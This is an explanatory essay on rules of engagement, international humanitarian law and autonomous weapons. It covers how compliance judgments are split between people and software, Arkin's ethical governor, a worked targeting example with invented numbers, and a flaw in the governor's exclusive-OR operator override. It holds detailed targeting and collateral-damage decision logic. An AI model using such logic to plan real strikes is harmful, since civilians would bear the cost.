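# Rules of engagement and military AI: whether human assessment of compliance can be kept

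## Rules of engagement and where machines enter the decision to fire

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders from a state or military command on when, how and against whom its troops may use force. They apply to a sentry at a checkpoint, the crew of a frigate tracking an unidentified aircraft, and a headquarters planning an air strike. In each case somebody has to judge whether the force they are about to use complies with the rules, and so far people have made that judgment. Software can now find a target, identify it, rank it against others, suggest a weapon and, in some systems, fire. When people did this work, they had a chance at each step to ask whether the attack complied.

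### Who issues the rules and how they reach a soldier

Governments keep most of their operational ROE secret, but two unclassified references describe the system in some detail. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) contains a menu of model rules that any country could use for training or operations. Its four drafters came from the British, Canadian, Australian and US forces. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of a US Army handbook for military lawyers, summarises the unclassified parts of the American standing rules of 2005.

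In the United States, the Secretary of Defense approves the standing rules and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, issues them. A combatant commander, who typically runs operations in one region, then adds measures for that region, and the commander of a task force adds more for the mission. *Rules of Engagement* gives the example of a task-force commander who receives rules with no limit on unobserved indirect fire (shells or rockets whose impact no observer can see), wants one, and writes it into the message that goes to the field. Commanders may tighten the rules they receive but may not loosen them on their own authority, and an American commander who tightens them must notify the Secretary of Defense.

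ROE combine law, policy and the needs of the mission. The law sets the outer limit, and no ROE can authorise what it prohibits. It consists mainly of international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, and each country's own statutes. Policy often adds restrictions. A government may rule out certain targets or weapons to avoid escalation or to influence opinion abroad. The mission can add further restrictions, so a unit on a training exercise overseas may have permission to fire only in self-defence.

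The two references differ on what commanders may do when the ROE do not mention a measure. Under the menu drafted by Cole and colleagues, commanders must assume that they may use such a measure only in self-defence. The American rules reserve some measures to the President, the Secretary or the combatant commanders, but otherwise generally let a commander use any available weapon or tactic unless a superior has restricted it. Anyone applying a set of ROE, or programming a machine to apply it, needs to know which convention its drafters followed.

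Most soldiers never see the full text of the rules of engagement. They carry a card with a short summary in plain imperative sentences, ideally with one idea in each. The handbook recommends printing each new edition in a different colour, or dating every card, so that nobody works from outdated rules. Nobody in a crisis will take out a card and read it, so soldiers have to absorb the rules beforehand, in exercises where role players go from verbal abuse to spitting to an attack with a knife or a gun.

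ROE can forbid an attack that the law would permit. Under IHL, a bridge that enemy reinforcements are about to cross may well be a lawful target, provided that destroying it offers a definite military advantage and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. But the ROE card that US Army and Marine personnel carried in 2003, reproduced in Human Rights Watch's *Rules of Engagement for U.S. Military Forces in Iraq*, barred them from targeting bridges, roads, railways, dams or pipelines except in self-defence or on a commander's order. If they had to fire on one, they were to disable it and avoid destroying it where possible. The reason was presumably practical, since an army that means to advance through a country and then run it wants the bridges intact. Commanders can also set a stricter limit on civilian harm than the law does. Cole and colleagues give the example of an order against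 attacks in which any collateral damage is foreseeable.

### Hostile act, hostile intent and positive identification

Under ROE, the two broad grounds for opening fire on a person are conduct and status. Conduct covers hostile acts and hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against a country's forces, or against people and property that the country has designated for protection. The American definition also includes force that directly obstructs the mission. Hostile intent is the threat of an imminent use of such force. "Imminent" need not mean immediate. Under the American rules, troops at any level may assess whether a use of force is imminent, based on all the facts known at the time.

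Cole and colleagues analyse hostile intent as capability together with intention. They list possible signs of it, such as aiming a weapon, closing to within weapon range or illuminating a ship with radar, but say that no checklist is conclusive. Troops can also test for intent. At a checkpoint, signs, loudspeakers, barriers and warning shots give an approaching driver several chances to stop, and the driver's response is evidence of intent.

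Under status-based rules, once a competent authority has declared a force hostile, troops may attack its members without waiting for a hostile act, unless those members are surrendering or are out of action through wounds or sickness. The decision to fire then depends almost entirely on identification. The Iraq card required positive identification before any engagement and defined it as "a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military target". A soldier who lacked that certainty had to refer the decision to the next higher commander. Other ROE specify how targets must be identified. Under the Sanremo model rules, a commander can require visual identification, or a set number of items from a list that includes thermal imaging, intercepted signals, flight path and the reply of an electronic friend-or-foe system.

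Soldiers do confuse self-defence with attacks on an enemy. According to the Lieber Institute's *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021), many American soldiers, commanders and military lawyers deployed with an outdated and incomplete understanding of self-defence, and treated it as the legal basis for using force when the law of armed conflict applied. Imprecise definitions in the 2005 standing rules of engagement contributed to the confusion.

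### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Whatever the ROE add, every attack in an armed conflict has to satisfy three rules of IHL. The standard text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. (The United States has not ratified it, but accepts distinction and proportionality as customary law.)

Distinction requires parties to a conflict to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives (Article 48, with details in Articles 51 and 52). Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality prohibits an attack whose expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated (Article 51(5)(b)). Precautions require parties to do what is feasible to verify targets and to spare civilians, through the choice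 of weapon, the method of attack and, where circumstances permit, a warning (Article 57).

Proportionality concerns what the attacker expects, so the number of civilian deaths does not by itself prove or disprove a breach. This rule differs from proportionality in self-defence, which limits force to what the threat requires. Article 57 places its heaviest duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and in 1977 nobody had much reason to ask whether "those" had to be people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its outline of the article, lists the duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful separately from the planners' duties, which suggests that the pilot or gunner has that duty too.

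### One attack, from detection to damage assessment

In a hypothetical strike on a rocket launcher that has been firing from farmland, a drone films the area, and software trained on pictures of military vehicles marks a shape under some trees. Without the software, an analyst would have to find that shape in hours of footage.

Next, to identify the target, the program attaches a label and a confidence score, and another program matches the spot with intercepted radio traffic and the track of the last rocket. The ROE in force determine whether the result counts as positive identification. One of the Sanremo model rules accepts only visual means, which include binoculars, telescopes and periscopes. It is unclear whether a classifier's label for a video frame would qualify.

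The launcher is usually one of several possible targets, and software can rank them by the commander's priorities. It can also check the launcher's location against the no-strike list, which records places that forces must not attack. Under the Joint Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), US regional commands keep this list in a central database, so a computer can search it easily. The search will still miss a clinic that opened in a farmhouse last week if nobody has added it to the list.

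Then the staff chooses a weapon and estimates the harm to civilians. The American method has five levels of analysis and uses reference tables that give an effects radius for each weapon. At the fifth level, analysts use population-density tables to help estimate casualties. Software can do much of this arithmetic and propose the weapon that lowers the estimate, and the Joint Staff already provides for automated tools. Combatant commanders must apply the method when they evaluate proportionality, but it estimates only the expected harm. They still have to judge how much putting the launcher out of action is worth and whether the harm would be excessive.

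Cole and colleagues offer an eleven-step model checklist for the decision to fire. The planner first confirms authority under the ROE and checks the no-strike and restricted-target lists. The planner must then establish that the launcher makes an effective contribution to enemy military action and that destroying it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. If civilian harm is likely, the planner also asks whether the ROE allow any, whether another target would bring the same advantage at less risk, whether the staff have taken all feasible precautions and given a warning where circumstances permit, and whether the harm would be excessive. Several of the possible answers rule out the attack, and others require the planner to take a precaution or look for a new target.

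The eleventh step permits the attack but adds a duty to keep monitoring and to reassess if circumstances change. A pilot, an operator or software then releases the weapon. If a family walks into the yard in the meantime, a person or a machine has to detect them and call off the strike.

Afterwards the drone films the site again. Damage assessment establishes whether the launcher still works and whom else the blast hit, and software can help by comparing images from before and after. The staff uses these findings to decide whether to strike again. Any later inquiry into whether the first strike complied with the rules of engagement will also need the findings.

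### Autonomous weapons, decision support and the loop

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) uses nearly the same definition and explains how such weapons work. People program in advance a target profile, which is a set of technical indicators that the weapon's sensors and software can recognise, and the weapon applies force when something in its surroundings matches. The users therefore commit themselves earlier than they would with an ordinary weapon, based on assumptions about conditions at the time of the attack, and may not know exactly what the weapon will strike, where or when.

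A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or proposes targets or plans, while a person formally decides. The programs that marked and ranked the launcher are of this kind. The same image classifier could be used in a decision-support system, which shows its output to an analyst, or in an autonomous weapon, which fires based on that output without a person deciding.

Governments have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. The Pentagon has its own policy definition, but Tan (2026) found in July that there was still no agreement on what the term means (*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*).

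Writers also sort systems by the human's place in the "loop" of selecting and attacking a target. In the loop, a human must approve each attack. On the loop, the system can attack by itself while a human watches and can stop it. Out of the loop, no human can intervene in time. The boundary between the last two is hard to draw in practice. The US Navy's Phalanx, a gun that shoots down incoming missiles at close range, allows for human control. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on lethal autonomous weapons, still groups it and Israel's Iron Dome with out-of-the-loop systems, on the ground that people cannot monitor and react at anything like the machine's pace. Others would call both supervised systems. It matters whether the operator has enough time to see a mistake and stop it, and that can change from one engagement to the next with the same equipment.

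The loop terms also don't describe how well the human does the job. An officer who approves every target after a glance still counts as in the loop, which is why many governments and campaigners ask for "meaningful human control", which requires the human's part to be substantive. A person can also be in the loop at the moment of firing when software has already found, identified and ranked the targets.

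The compliance assessment is the judgment of whether a particular use of force satisfies the ROE and IHL. In the farmland strike, it is spread across several points: at identification, in the choice of weapon, when the commander weighs harm against advantage, and while the weapon is on its way. With decision-support software, the commander still makes the final judgment, but relies on information the software has assembled. With an autonomous weapon, people have to assess what they can before activation, and anything that depends on the scene at the moment of attack is either left to the target profile or not assessed at all.

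Boulanin and colleagues found that IHL does not settle in general whether this is acceptable. If the law regulates only effects, any combination of humans and machines is acceptable as long as the results are lawful. If it also requires humans to do the evaluation, a person must carry out some steps, however well the software performs. Both readings require knowing which part of the compliance assessment takes place at each step of an attack, and whether a person or a program actually performs it.

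## What judging compliance with the rules involves

Before anyone fires on the suspected rocket launcher in the farmland strike, somebody has to judge whether the shape under the trees is a launcher or a farm vehicle, and whether the people around it are reloading, running away or trying to surrender. If civilians live nearby, the commander must also weigh the expected harm to them against the military advantage. When the law and the ROE permit the attack, the commander still has to decide whether to attack.

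Strictly speaking, deciding whether to use a permission goes beyond compliance, because a commander who holds fire usually breaks no rule. It still belongs with classifying, interpreting conduct and weighing, because the same person often makes all four judgments together, sometimes within a second or two.

### Tanks, medics and surrender

Software is best at classifying objects. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, Sparrow (2015) thought existing systems could easily tell a tank from civilian cars and trucks. He thought submarines, warships, fighter aircraft and radar installations were also comparatively easy to identify because they have distinctive features. For enemy troops, he suggested a rough test that would count as a soldier every human-sized heat signature within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm.

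That test would also pick out an armed medic. Medics may carry light weapons to defend themselves and the wounded without losing their legal protection. An infantryman who helps carry a stretcher does not gain that protection, although the wounded soldier on the stretcher has it. Reed, in *What Comes After Geneva?*, recalls an argument about such cases at an improvised drone school near Kyiv, and asks how an operator watching a narrow drone feed is supposed to tell a medic from an armed soldier with a stretcher. The camera shows a uniform, a rifle and a stretcher, but the man's legal protection depends on his job, which may not be visible.

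Judging surrender is harder still. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks on anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight. This includes a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", as long as he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. The article also protects people whom the attacker should have recognised as out of the fight in the circumstances, so failing to notice is not in itself a defence.

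A fighter comes out of a doorway with one arm raised and the other behind the door frame. He may be surrendering with a wounded arm, or he may be holding a grenade. A machine first has to detect whether he has dropped his rifle, left cover and put up his hands, possibly through smoke and in bad light. Sparrow considered this much harder than detecting a human being. The machine then has to infer what the fighter intends, because the signals of surrender vary with the situation. For example, troops who have just lost men to a false surrender will read a raised arm differently.

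Sparrow expected both problems to last for perhaps several decades, though he saw no reason in principle why a machine could not do what people do. Computer vision has improved greatly since 2015, so his point about perception is now more dated than his point about context. He also examined four ways around the problem and concluded that none was likely to succeed entirely: requiring the weapon to request permission from a human controller, restricting its targets or munitions, using beacons to signal surrender, and confining it to particular domains.

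### An armed person who may be a child

A footnote in *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021), by the French Ministry of Defence's Defence Ethics Committee, describes another hard case, in which a person with the build of an adult and the features of a child threatens a soldier with a weapon. The committee says that this always poses a dilemma, and that even soldiers do not know how to resolve such situations the same way every time. Their decision depends on the context, the ROE and whatever weak signals they pick up from their surroundings.

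A better classifier would settle only part of this. Suppose software could tell the soldier, correctly, that the person is fourteen. Civilians of any age lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and ROE on self-defence usually depend on the threat. So the soldier probably has permission to fire whatever the person's age. Knowing the age may still affect whether he fires or instead takes cover, shouts a warning or waits another second at some risk to himself. ROE mostly state what troops may do and rarely require them to shoot, and many people see moral value in the restraint this allows.

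Corn (2016) notes in *Autonomous weapons systems* that even where troops may attack enemy fighters on sight, a commander may have mission-related reasons to order them to attempt capture. Corn therefore thinks an autonomous weapon needs to be able to assess when to offer an enemy the chance to surrender, as well as when the enemy is already out of the fight.

### Ray Ramos's engagement in Afghanistan

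In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made in August 2009 while leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the Khost mountains. The platoon was twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight, had taken several casualties and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers, looking through high-power scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to engage. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and the other by a ricochet that nearly blinded him.

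The error was in identifying who was at that spot. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone misunderstood the rules. With three matching reports, Ramos could fairly have claimed the "reasonable certainty" that the Iraq card of 2003 required. The intercepts showed that the enemy was close, but not that the movement in the scopes was the enemy's. They may also have led the snipers and gunners to expect enemy fighters, which would make the three reports less independent than they seemed.

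Ramos concludes that machines should inform the decision to kill and that people should go on making it. "AI computes; it does not judge," he writes. The case he describes supports the first claim better than the second, because the human judgment failed and, as he grants, software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. His example of a city street supports the second claim better. A child crouching by the road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and a figure at a window may be hanging out laundry or preparing to fire. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to misread.

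### Why three of the judgments resist rules

Designers can often break classification down into measurable features. The case against doing the same for conduct, weighing and the use of permissions starts with the wording of the law. Legal philosophers call a term open-textured when it has clear applications but no settled boundary. "Excessive", "feasible" and "imminent" are open-textured, as is "clearly" in the requirement that a fighter clearly express an intention to surrender. More careful drafting helps only up to a point, because a definition of "excessive" would need other open-textured terms.

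A further difficulty with proportionality is that the commander must weigh civilian deaths against the value of silencing the launcher, and the two have no common unit. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, a team that included Daniel Statman and Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan gave two wartime scenarios to 289 academic experts in the law and ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers and 960 US citizens, and asked how much harm to civilians would be legitimate. The experts did not agree on a number, and neither did the officers. Israeli officers tolerated fewer civilian casualties than American officers did. Sulitzeanu-Kenan said that converting military value into a permitted number of deaths would require a coefficient, and that the experts could not supply one.

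Their answers were not arbitrary, however. In *Unreliable Protection* (2020), the journal article on the experiment, academics and officers responded well to the factors that ought to matter, while laypeople did not. The academics and officers could still disagree about where the limit lay. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up, treats this disagreement as a serious reason to doubt that experts can give practical guidance. It suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which starts from the character of the person who acts.

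A commander can still set a numerical limit on collateral damage by order. Cole and colleagues describe an order against attacks with any foreseeable collateral damage, which sets the limit at zero. A program could apply that limit to an estimate of the damage, but a person would have done the weighing beforehand.

The third part of the argument is that judging compliance depends on context. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) draws on a Stockholm workshop with 27 legal experts. Participants gave four reasons why IHL limits reliance on autonomous weapons, one of which was that some rules require context-based judgments that nobody can translate into technical indicators. The raised arm in the doorway is an example, since its meaning depends on what happened on that street an hour earlier.

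These arguments are stronger objections to writing all the rules into software than to having machines judge compliance at all. Soldiers also judge without a complete set of rules, and a program that learns from examples would not need one. But it would need examples with agreed answers, and the experts could not agree on any for excessive harm.

### Comparing machines with real soldiers

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that their critics have an ideal soldier in mind. According to Heller (2023), the critiques all assume a human who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. Few people would fit that description after twenty hours of fighting. Corn calls the soldier an autonomous weapon system, which armies send into battle even though no training can guarantee lawful conduct. His example of a defect that nobody detects in time is Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, who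 massacred Afghan villagers in 2012. On this view, the proper test is whether the machine would make fewer or less serious errors than the soldiers who would otherwise do the job.

Some comparison of this kind seems unavoidable, because a demand for zero errors would rule out infantry as well. Corn also notes that troops in close combat do not weigh decisions in the careful way that armies expect of a headquarters staff, and he sees no reason to demand more of a machine that replaces those troops. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) considers the objection that machines miss subtle signs of surrender or injury, but still defends autonomous weapons as a step towards less brutal warfare.

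Bo (2025), replying to Heller, considers the comparison of "Humans vs. AWS" (autonomous weapon systems) flawed and disputes the claim that these weapons will achieve unprecedented accuracy. Comparing error rates also requires a way to tell errors from correct answers. Testers can check whether a target was a tank by inspecting the wreck. They often cannot check whether a man was surrendering, because he may be dead and unable to say what he meant. To score judgments about excessive harm, they would have to prefer one group of experts to another. There may be no error to count if both firing and holding fire were lawful. The comparative test therefore works best for classification, which is also the task machines do best.

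### Before, during and after an attack

People can assess compliance before, during or after an attack, and they have different information at each stage.

Before a weapon is used, lawyers and engineers review it, and a commander then chooses the conditions of its use. The French Ministry of Defence's committee wants the command to set a framework for each mission that specifies the target, limits in space and time, constraints and the rules of engagement. The committee says the weapon should never be able to leave that framework unless the chain of command intervenes. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, similarly urges the Pentagon to stop fixating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon and to define appropriate human judgment throughout the engagement process.

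During the attack, somebody may be able to see who is there. This is when the duty to call off an unlawful attack matters most, and the French committee would let only the chain of command change the targets or cancel the mission. With some existing weapons, nobody can check the target after launch. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the department's directive on autonomous weapons, described one of these to Schneider. A pilot launches a missile at what he believes is an enemy radar, and after some distance the missile switches on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it without any human supervision. The radar may be on top of a school or a hospital. Armed forces have used such missiles since the 1980s, and rely on the pilot's judgment at launch.

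Damage assessment, and sometimes an investigation, follows an attack. Under IHL, investigators may consider only the information available when the decision was made, which is hard when they already know how the attack ended. Broude and Levy (2019), in *Outcome Bias and Expertise*, gave fictional cases to laypeople, legal experts and people with field experience to test for such cognitive biases. Evidence can also mislead. Reed once entered Ukraine as a civilian in a vehicle normally used for humanitarian work, carrying a drone he intended to fly. He writes that if someone had struck the vehicle, footage of the aftermath could easily have passed for evidence of an attack on a humanitarian mission.

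Autonomy adds questions about the machine and about the people who designed it and chose to use it. The French committee considers a case in which a system such as the Phalanx gun destroys a non-hostile aircraft. Investigators would have to find out who decided to use the system in that environment, whether those people knew about the potential error, and whether the designers had documented the risk. Investigators may also lack basic facts. According to Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, an opinion piece critical of such systems, the US Department of War said it could not determine whether AI had played a part in strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024.

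### Corn's argument for moving assurance earlier

Corn wants most of the assurance that a fully autonomous weapon will comply with the rules to come before it reaches the field. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. For a rifle or a bomb, this review is only a preliminary step, because compliance depends far more on the people who later decide when, where and how to use it. Corn argues that with a fully autonomous weapon, compliance depends more on the review than on the commander, who releases the weapon under set criteria and then has very little influence over what it does. He compares the weapon to a recruit who goes straight from basic training into combat, though even the recruit would learn something from his leaders on arrival.

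He proposes three measures. The military command that wants the weapon must define its task and purpose precisely (for instance, to find and suppress enemy air defences), so that the lawyers know which use they are reviewing. The state must set compliance standards that every autonomous weapon must meet before deployment. Experienced lawyers who have studied the system's AI must conduct a rigorous legal review.

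Corn asks for more confidence in the weapon than in a soldier, partly because engineers can test and debug software more thoroughly than anyone can examine a human mind, and partly because the commander cannot correct the weapon later. Once the weapon meets that standard, Corn would give it the same authority to use lethal force as a soldier.

Corn would also hold the official who approved an autonomous weapon criminally responsible if its actions violated the law after an objectively insufficient review. This extends the principle that commanders answer for crimes they should have known their subordinates would commit. He admits that current doctrine does not cover such officials, since procurement officials rarely command anyone.

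Corn's best evidence is a comparison between the anti-personnel landmine and the Phalanx. Neither can tell a lawful target from an unlawful one. Many states have banned the mine, which a child can set off as easily as a soldier, but the Phalanx has caused no comparable alarm. Corn's explanation is that hardly anything except an attacking missile would approach a warship at sea in a way that triggers the gun. People chose conditions of use that made further judgment at the moment of firing largely unnecessary.

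The weak point in Corn's argument is his confidence in debugging. Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* distinguishes automated systems, which apply clear, repeatable rules to unambiguous data, from autonomous ones, which make decisions under uncertainty. Automated systems are much easier to test thoroughly. The French committee, writing five years after Corn, warned that the correlations in machine-learning systems are mostly meaningless to humans, which can make the results difficult to explain. A system that keeps learning during a mission could also begin to behave in ways its designers never intended, and the lawyers' review would then no longer describe its behavior accurately.

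### What an early assessment cannot foresee

Even a perfect review would miss some relevant facts, because they do not exist yet when it takes place. Engineers can test whether a weapon recognises raised hands, but nobody can know in advance whether a particular fighter will surrender. The military advantage of a strike can also change. If the front moves and a rocket launcher runs out of rockets, a strike on it that was proportionate in the morning may be excessive by evening.

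How much a weapon's ability to recognise surrender matters depends partly on how long the weapon operates by itself. Sparrow distinguishes weapons on a "tight leash" from those on a "long leash" by how much opportunity they have to operate independently between release and impact. He thinks a weapon that cannot reliably recognise surrender may still be ethical to use if the target has only a short time to surrender. He thinks weapons that operate for long periods will remain controversial until they can recognise surrender reliably.

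States disagree about how far in advance users can meet their duties under IHL. Bruun and colleagues found a related dispute over the rule that an attack must be directed at a "specific military objective". Some hold that a class of targets is specific enough, which would let a commander approve attacks on any tank of a certain type in an area, for example. Others hold that the objective must be one particular target, which would let a commander approve far less in advance.

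A Russian drone attack on Zaporizhzhia, in Ukraine, on 6 July 2026 is an example of such a division of labour. Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there's no going back*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that operators programmed the drone to fly towards a petrol station and left the onboard software to select the exact object to attack, most likely propane tanks. The drone missed its target, exploded nearby and killed three civilians. Because it missed, the deaths are not evidence that the software misidentified anything. The operators could have foreseen that there would be people around a petrol station, but not who would be there when the drone arrived.

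## Writing the rules into the weapon's software

When nobody is watching a weapon, its software has to apply any rule that depends on the scene at the moment of attack. The best-known attempt to write such rules into software is the ethical governor, which Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) describe in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*. The US Army Research Office funded the work. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, hoped that robots built this way could eventually behave better in battle than soldiers do.

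### The ethical governor

An ethical governor is a software component that blocks a weapon's lethal action unless the action satisfies encoded rules. The name comes from James Watt's device for keeping a steam engine within safe limits. In Arkin's design, the governor sits between the control software, which proposes the robot's next action, and the hardware that carries it out. If that action is to fire, the governor either allows it or replaces it with a non-lethal one. It also reports which rule blocked the shot, so that the planning software or the operator can look for another way to carry out the mission.

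Programmers write each rule as a constraint, a record with a plain-language description, a legal origin, a logical formula and a flag showing whether it is active. Forbidding constraints come from the law of war or the ROE. Obligating constraints, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged", come from the ROE and state when the robot must use lethal force. The prototype keeps the law-of-war constraints in long-term memory, where changing them requires two-key permission, and the ROE for each mission in short-term memory.

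The formulas apply to simple statements about the scene, such as "target is within the kill zone" or "target is near a medical facility". Another part of the software generates these statements from sensor readings, maps and mission data. The perception software assigns each possible target a class, such as combatant or non-combatant, and a degree of certainty. The planners set a minimum certainty for each class before the mission.

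The governor evaluates all this in a fixed order. It acts only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and somebody has accepted responsibility. It then checks whether the target's identification reaches the minimum certainty. Next come the forbidding constraints, and a single true one blocks the shot. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the software tells friendly forces to take a prisoner. Once every forbidding constraint has come out false, the governor looks for an obligating constraint that is true, and without one it does not fire. Finally, it searches for a weapon and a release point that keep collateral damage acceptable. In symbols, the condition for firing is:

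permission = D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ F₂ ∨ … ∨ Fₙ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ O₂ ∨ … ∨ Oₘ) ∧ P

D means that the identification is certain enough, each F is a forbidding constraint, each O is an obligating constraint, and P means that the search has found an acceptable weapon and release point.

Soldiers' ROE mostly contain permissions, but Arkin wanted a robot to have an obligation before it fires. A companion report, *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009), argues that a robot should use lethal force only when its mission requires it, because the operator can then inspect each obligation beforehand and accept responsibility for it. The governor lets the robot fire if an obligating constraint is true and no forbidding one is, unless the operator steps in. Requiring an obligation makes responsibility easier to trace, but it also removes a soldier's freedom to hold fire, for instance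 against an armed child.

A rule can also change its meaning on the way into code. One constraint in the prototype has a description that prohibits attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science. Its formula is "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark", which prohibits attacks on any identified target near such a building. That is a broader rule, and a programmer has to decide how near is too near. Arkin and colleagues accept that great responsibility falls on the people who write ROE for robots and on those who translate them into a form that machines can use. (Some engineers would now like language models to do part of this interpreting.)

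Arkin told Robohub, a robotics website, that the logic need not be deep because so much of the material is explicit. That fairly describes a rule against attacking hospitals, but not one against "excessive" civilian harm, for which the prototype uses a table and a search.

### Choosing a weapon and a release point

The table has five levels of military necessity. The governor permits no collateral damage at level 1, low collateral damage at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. The table is in effect the coefficient that Sulitzeanu-Kenan said the experts on proportionality could not supply. Arkin and colleagues call their own values purely hypothetical, so anyone who fielded the governor would have to fill in the table and thereby weigh collateral damage against military necessity.

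The search starts with the most effective weapon for the target. It goes through the release points from which that weapon would destroy the target and discards any that would violate a forbidding constraint. For each remaining point, it estimates the "carnage", meaning damage to structures and casualties among civilians, enemies and friendly forces, and it keeps the point with the lowest estimate. If that estimate is acceptable at the given level of necessity, the governor returns the weapon and the release point. Otherwise it moves to the next weapon, and if no weapon is left it blocks the attack.

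Arkin's team demonstrated the governor in a simulation. An unmanned aircraft with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 guided bombs flew a set route, with orders to attack groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside two kill zones. The targets had a necessity level of 2. For the test, the control software tried to attack every enemy it identified, so only the governor could prevent an attack.

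In one scenario, the aircraft found enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery. The constraint on cultural landmarks applied, so the governor blocked the attack. The scenario re-enacts a 2006 case in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. In the other scenario, the aircraft found a convoy with a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The governor rejected release points from which a GBU-12 bomb would have damaged the hospital or the apartment building. It permitted the attack from a point that spared both, although anyone in the taxi might have died.

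The governor worked as its designers intended in both scenarios. But the simulated aircraft had identified its targets correctly, and the map already showed the cemetery and the hospital, so the demonstration tested the governor's logic without testing perception. The researchers describe the work as only a proof of concept and do not claim that their constraints capture everything a battlefield requires.

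### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A drone finds a rocket launcher inside its kill zone, 120 metres from a clinic. The perception software identifies the launcher with 93 per cent confidence, above the required minimum of 90. The ROE for the mission require the drone to engage launchers and forbid any damage to the clinic. The commander has set the necessity level at 2, which permits up to one expected civilian death. Level 3 would permit up to five. The drone carries a bomb and a small missile.

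| Option | Chance of destroying the launcher | Damages the clinic | Expected civilian deaths | Result at level 2 | Result at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb, aimed at the launcher | 90% | Yes | 4 | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Bomb, aimed 40 metres further from the clinic | 85% | No | 3 | Too much harm | Chosen |
| Missile, aimed at the launcher | 60% | No | 0.2 | Chosen | Never considered |

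The governor evaluates the bomb first because it is more likely to destroy the launcher. A direct hit would damage the clinic, so the governor rejects that option regardless of the launcher's military value. Aiming 40 metres further away would spare the clinic but endanger a family in a farmhouse, with three expected deaths, which is above the limit. The governor then evaluates the missile, calculates 0.2 expected deaths and permits the attack.

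At level 3, three expected deaths are within the limit. The search stops at the bomb and never evaluates the missile, which would reduce the expected deaths from 3 to 0.2, because the published algorithm minimises harm for one weapon at a time and returns the first acceptable result. The law requires more, because the duty of precautions extends to the choice of weapon. A programmer could make the search compare every weapon before choosing, but somebody would then have to decide how many civilian lives an extra 25 percentage points of success are worth, which the table does not specify.

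### Overriding the governor

Arkin and colleagues' design also lets the operator overrule the governor in either direction. The governor sets a variable called Permission-to-Fire to true or false, and the operator's override reverses it. The final value is therefore the exclusive OR of the governor's setting and the override, which is true when exactly one of them is true.

| Governor's verdict | Operator overrides | Weapon can fire |
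|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No |

One person can stop an attack without giving a reason. Arkin described this override to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, as a big red button that says "don't shoot". Forcing an attack that would break the rules is deliberately slower, and two people have to authorise it, ideally the operator and his immediate superior. The screen lists each rule that the attack would violate, and the operator must tick them off one by one. The system then sends a record to higher authorities for review. The researchers suggest that it may be wise to leave out this second override, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

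Exclusive OR is an awkward choice for a safety control, and two separate controls would be safer. The governor recomputes its verdict on every cycle, so new evidence can change the verdict from "yes" to "no" after an operator has used the override to stop an attack. If the override is still active, the formula then gives permission to fire. The requirement for two people would prevent this only if the software checked, on every cycle, whether the override was stopping an attack or permitting one.

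Before a mission, another component, the responsibility advisor, shows the operator each obligation in plain language, with related cases from the news, and any prohibition that has changed since the operator's training. The operator accepts them one at a time and types his name. In the only experiment in the report, an experimenter played an inexperienced user and confirmed that the advisor displayed the right rules for two missions. The report left it to later experiments to test whether real operators obey the law more often with the advisor.

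### When the target is misidentified

Suppose the vehicle near the clinic is a crop sprayer, but the perception software still classifies it as a launcher with 93 per cent confidence. Every later step gives the same result as before, and the governor permits the missile. The logic has not failed, because the governor applies its rules to the facts it receives without checking whether those facts are true. Ray Ramos's platoon in Afghanistan made the same kind of mistake when it applied its rules to the wrong people.

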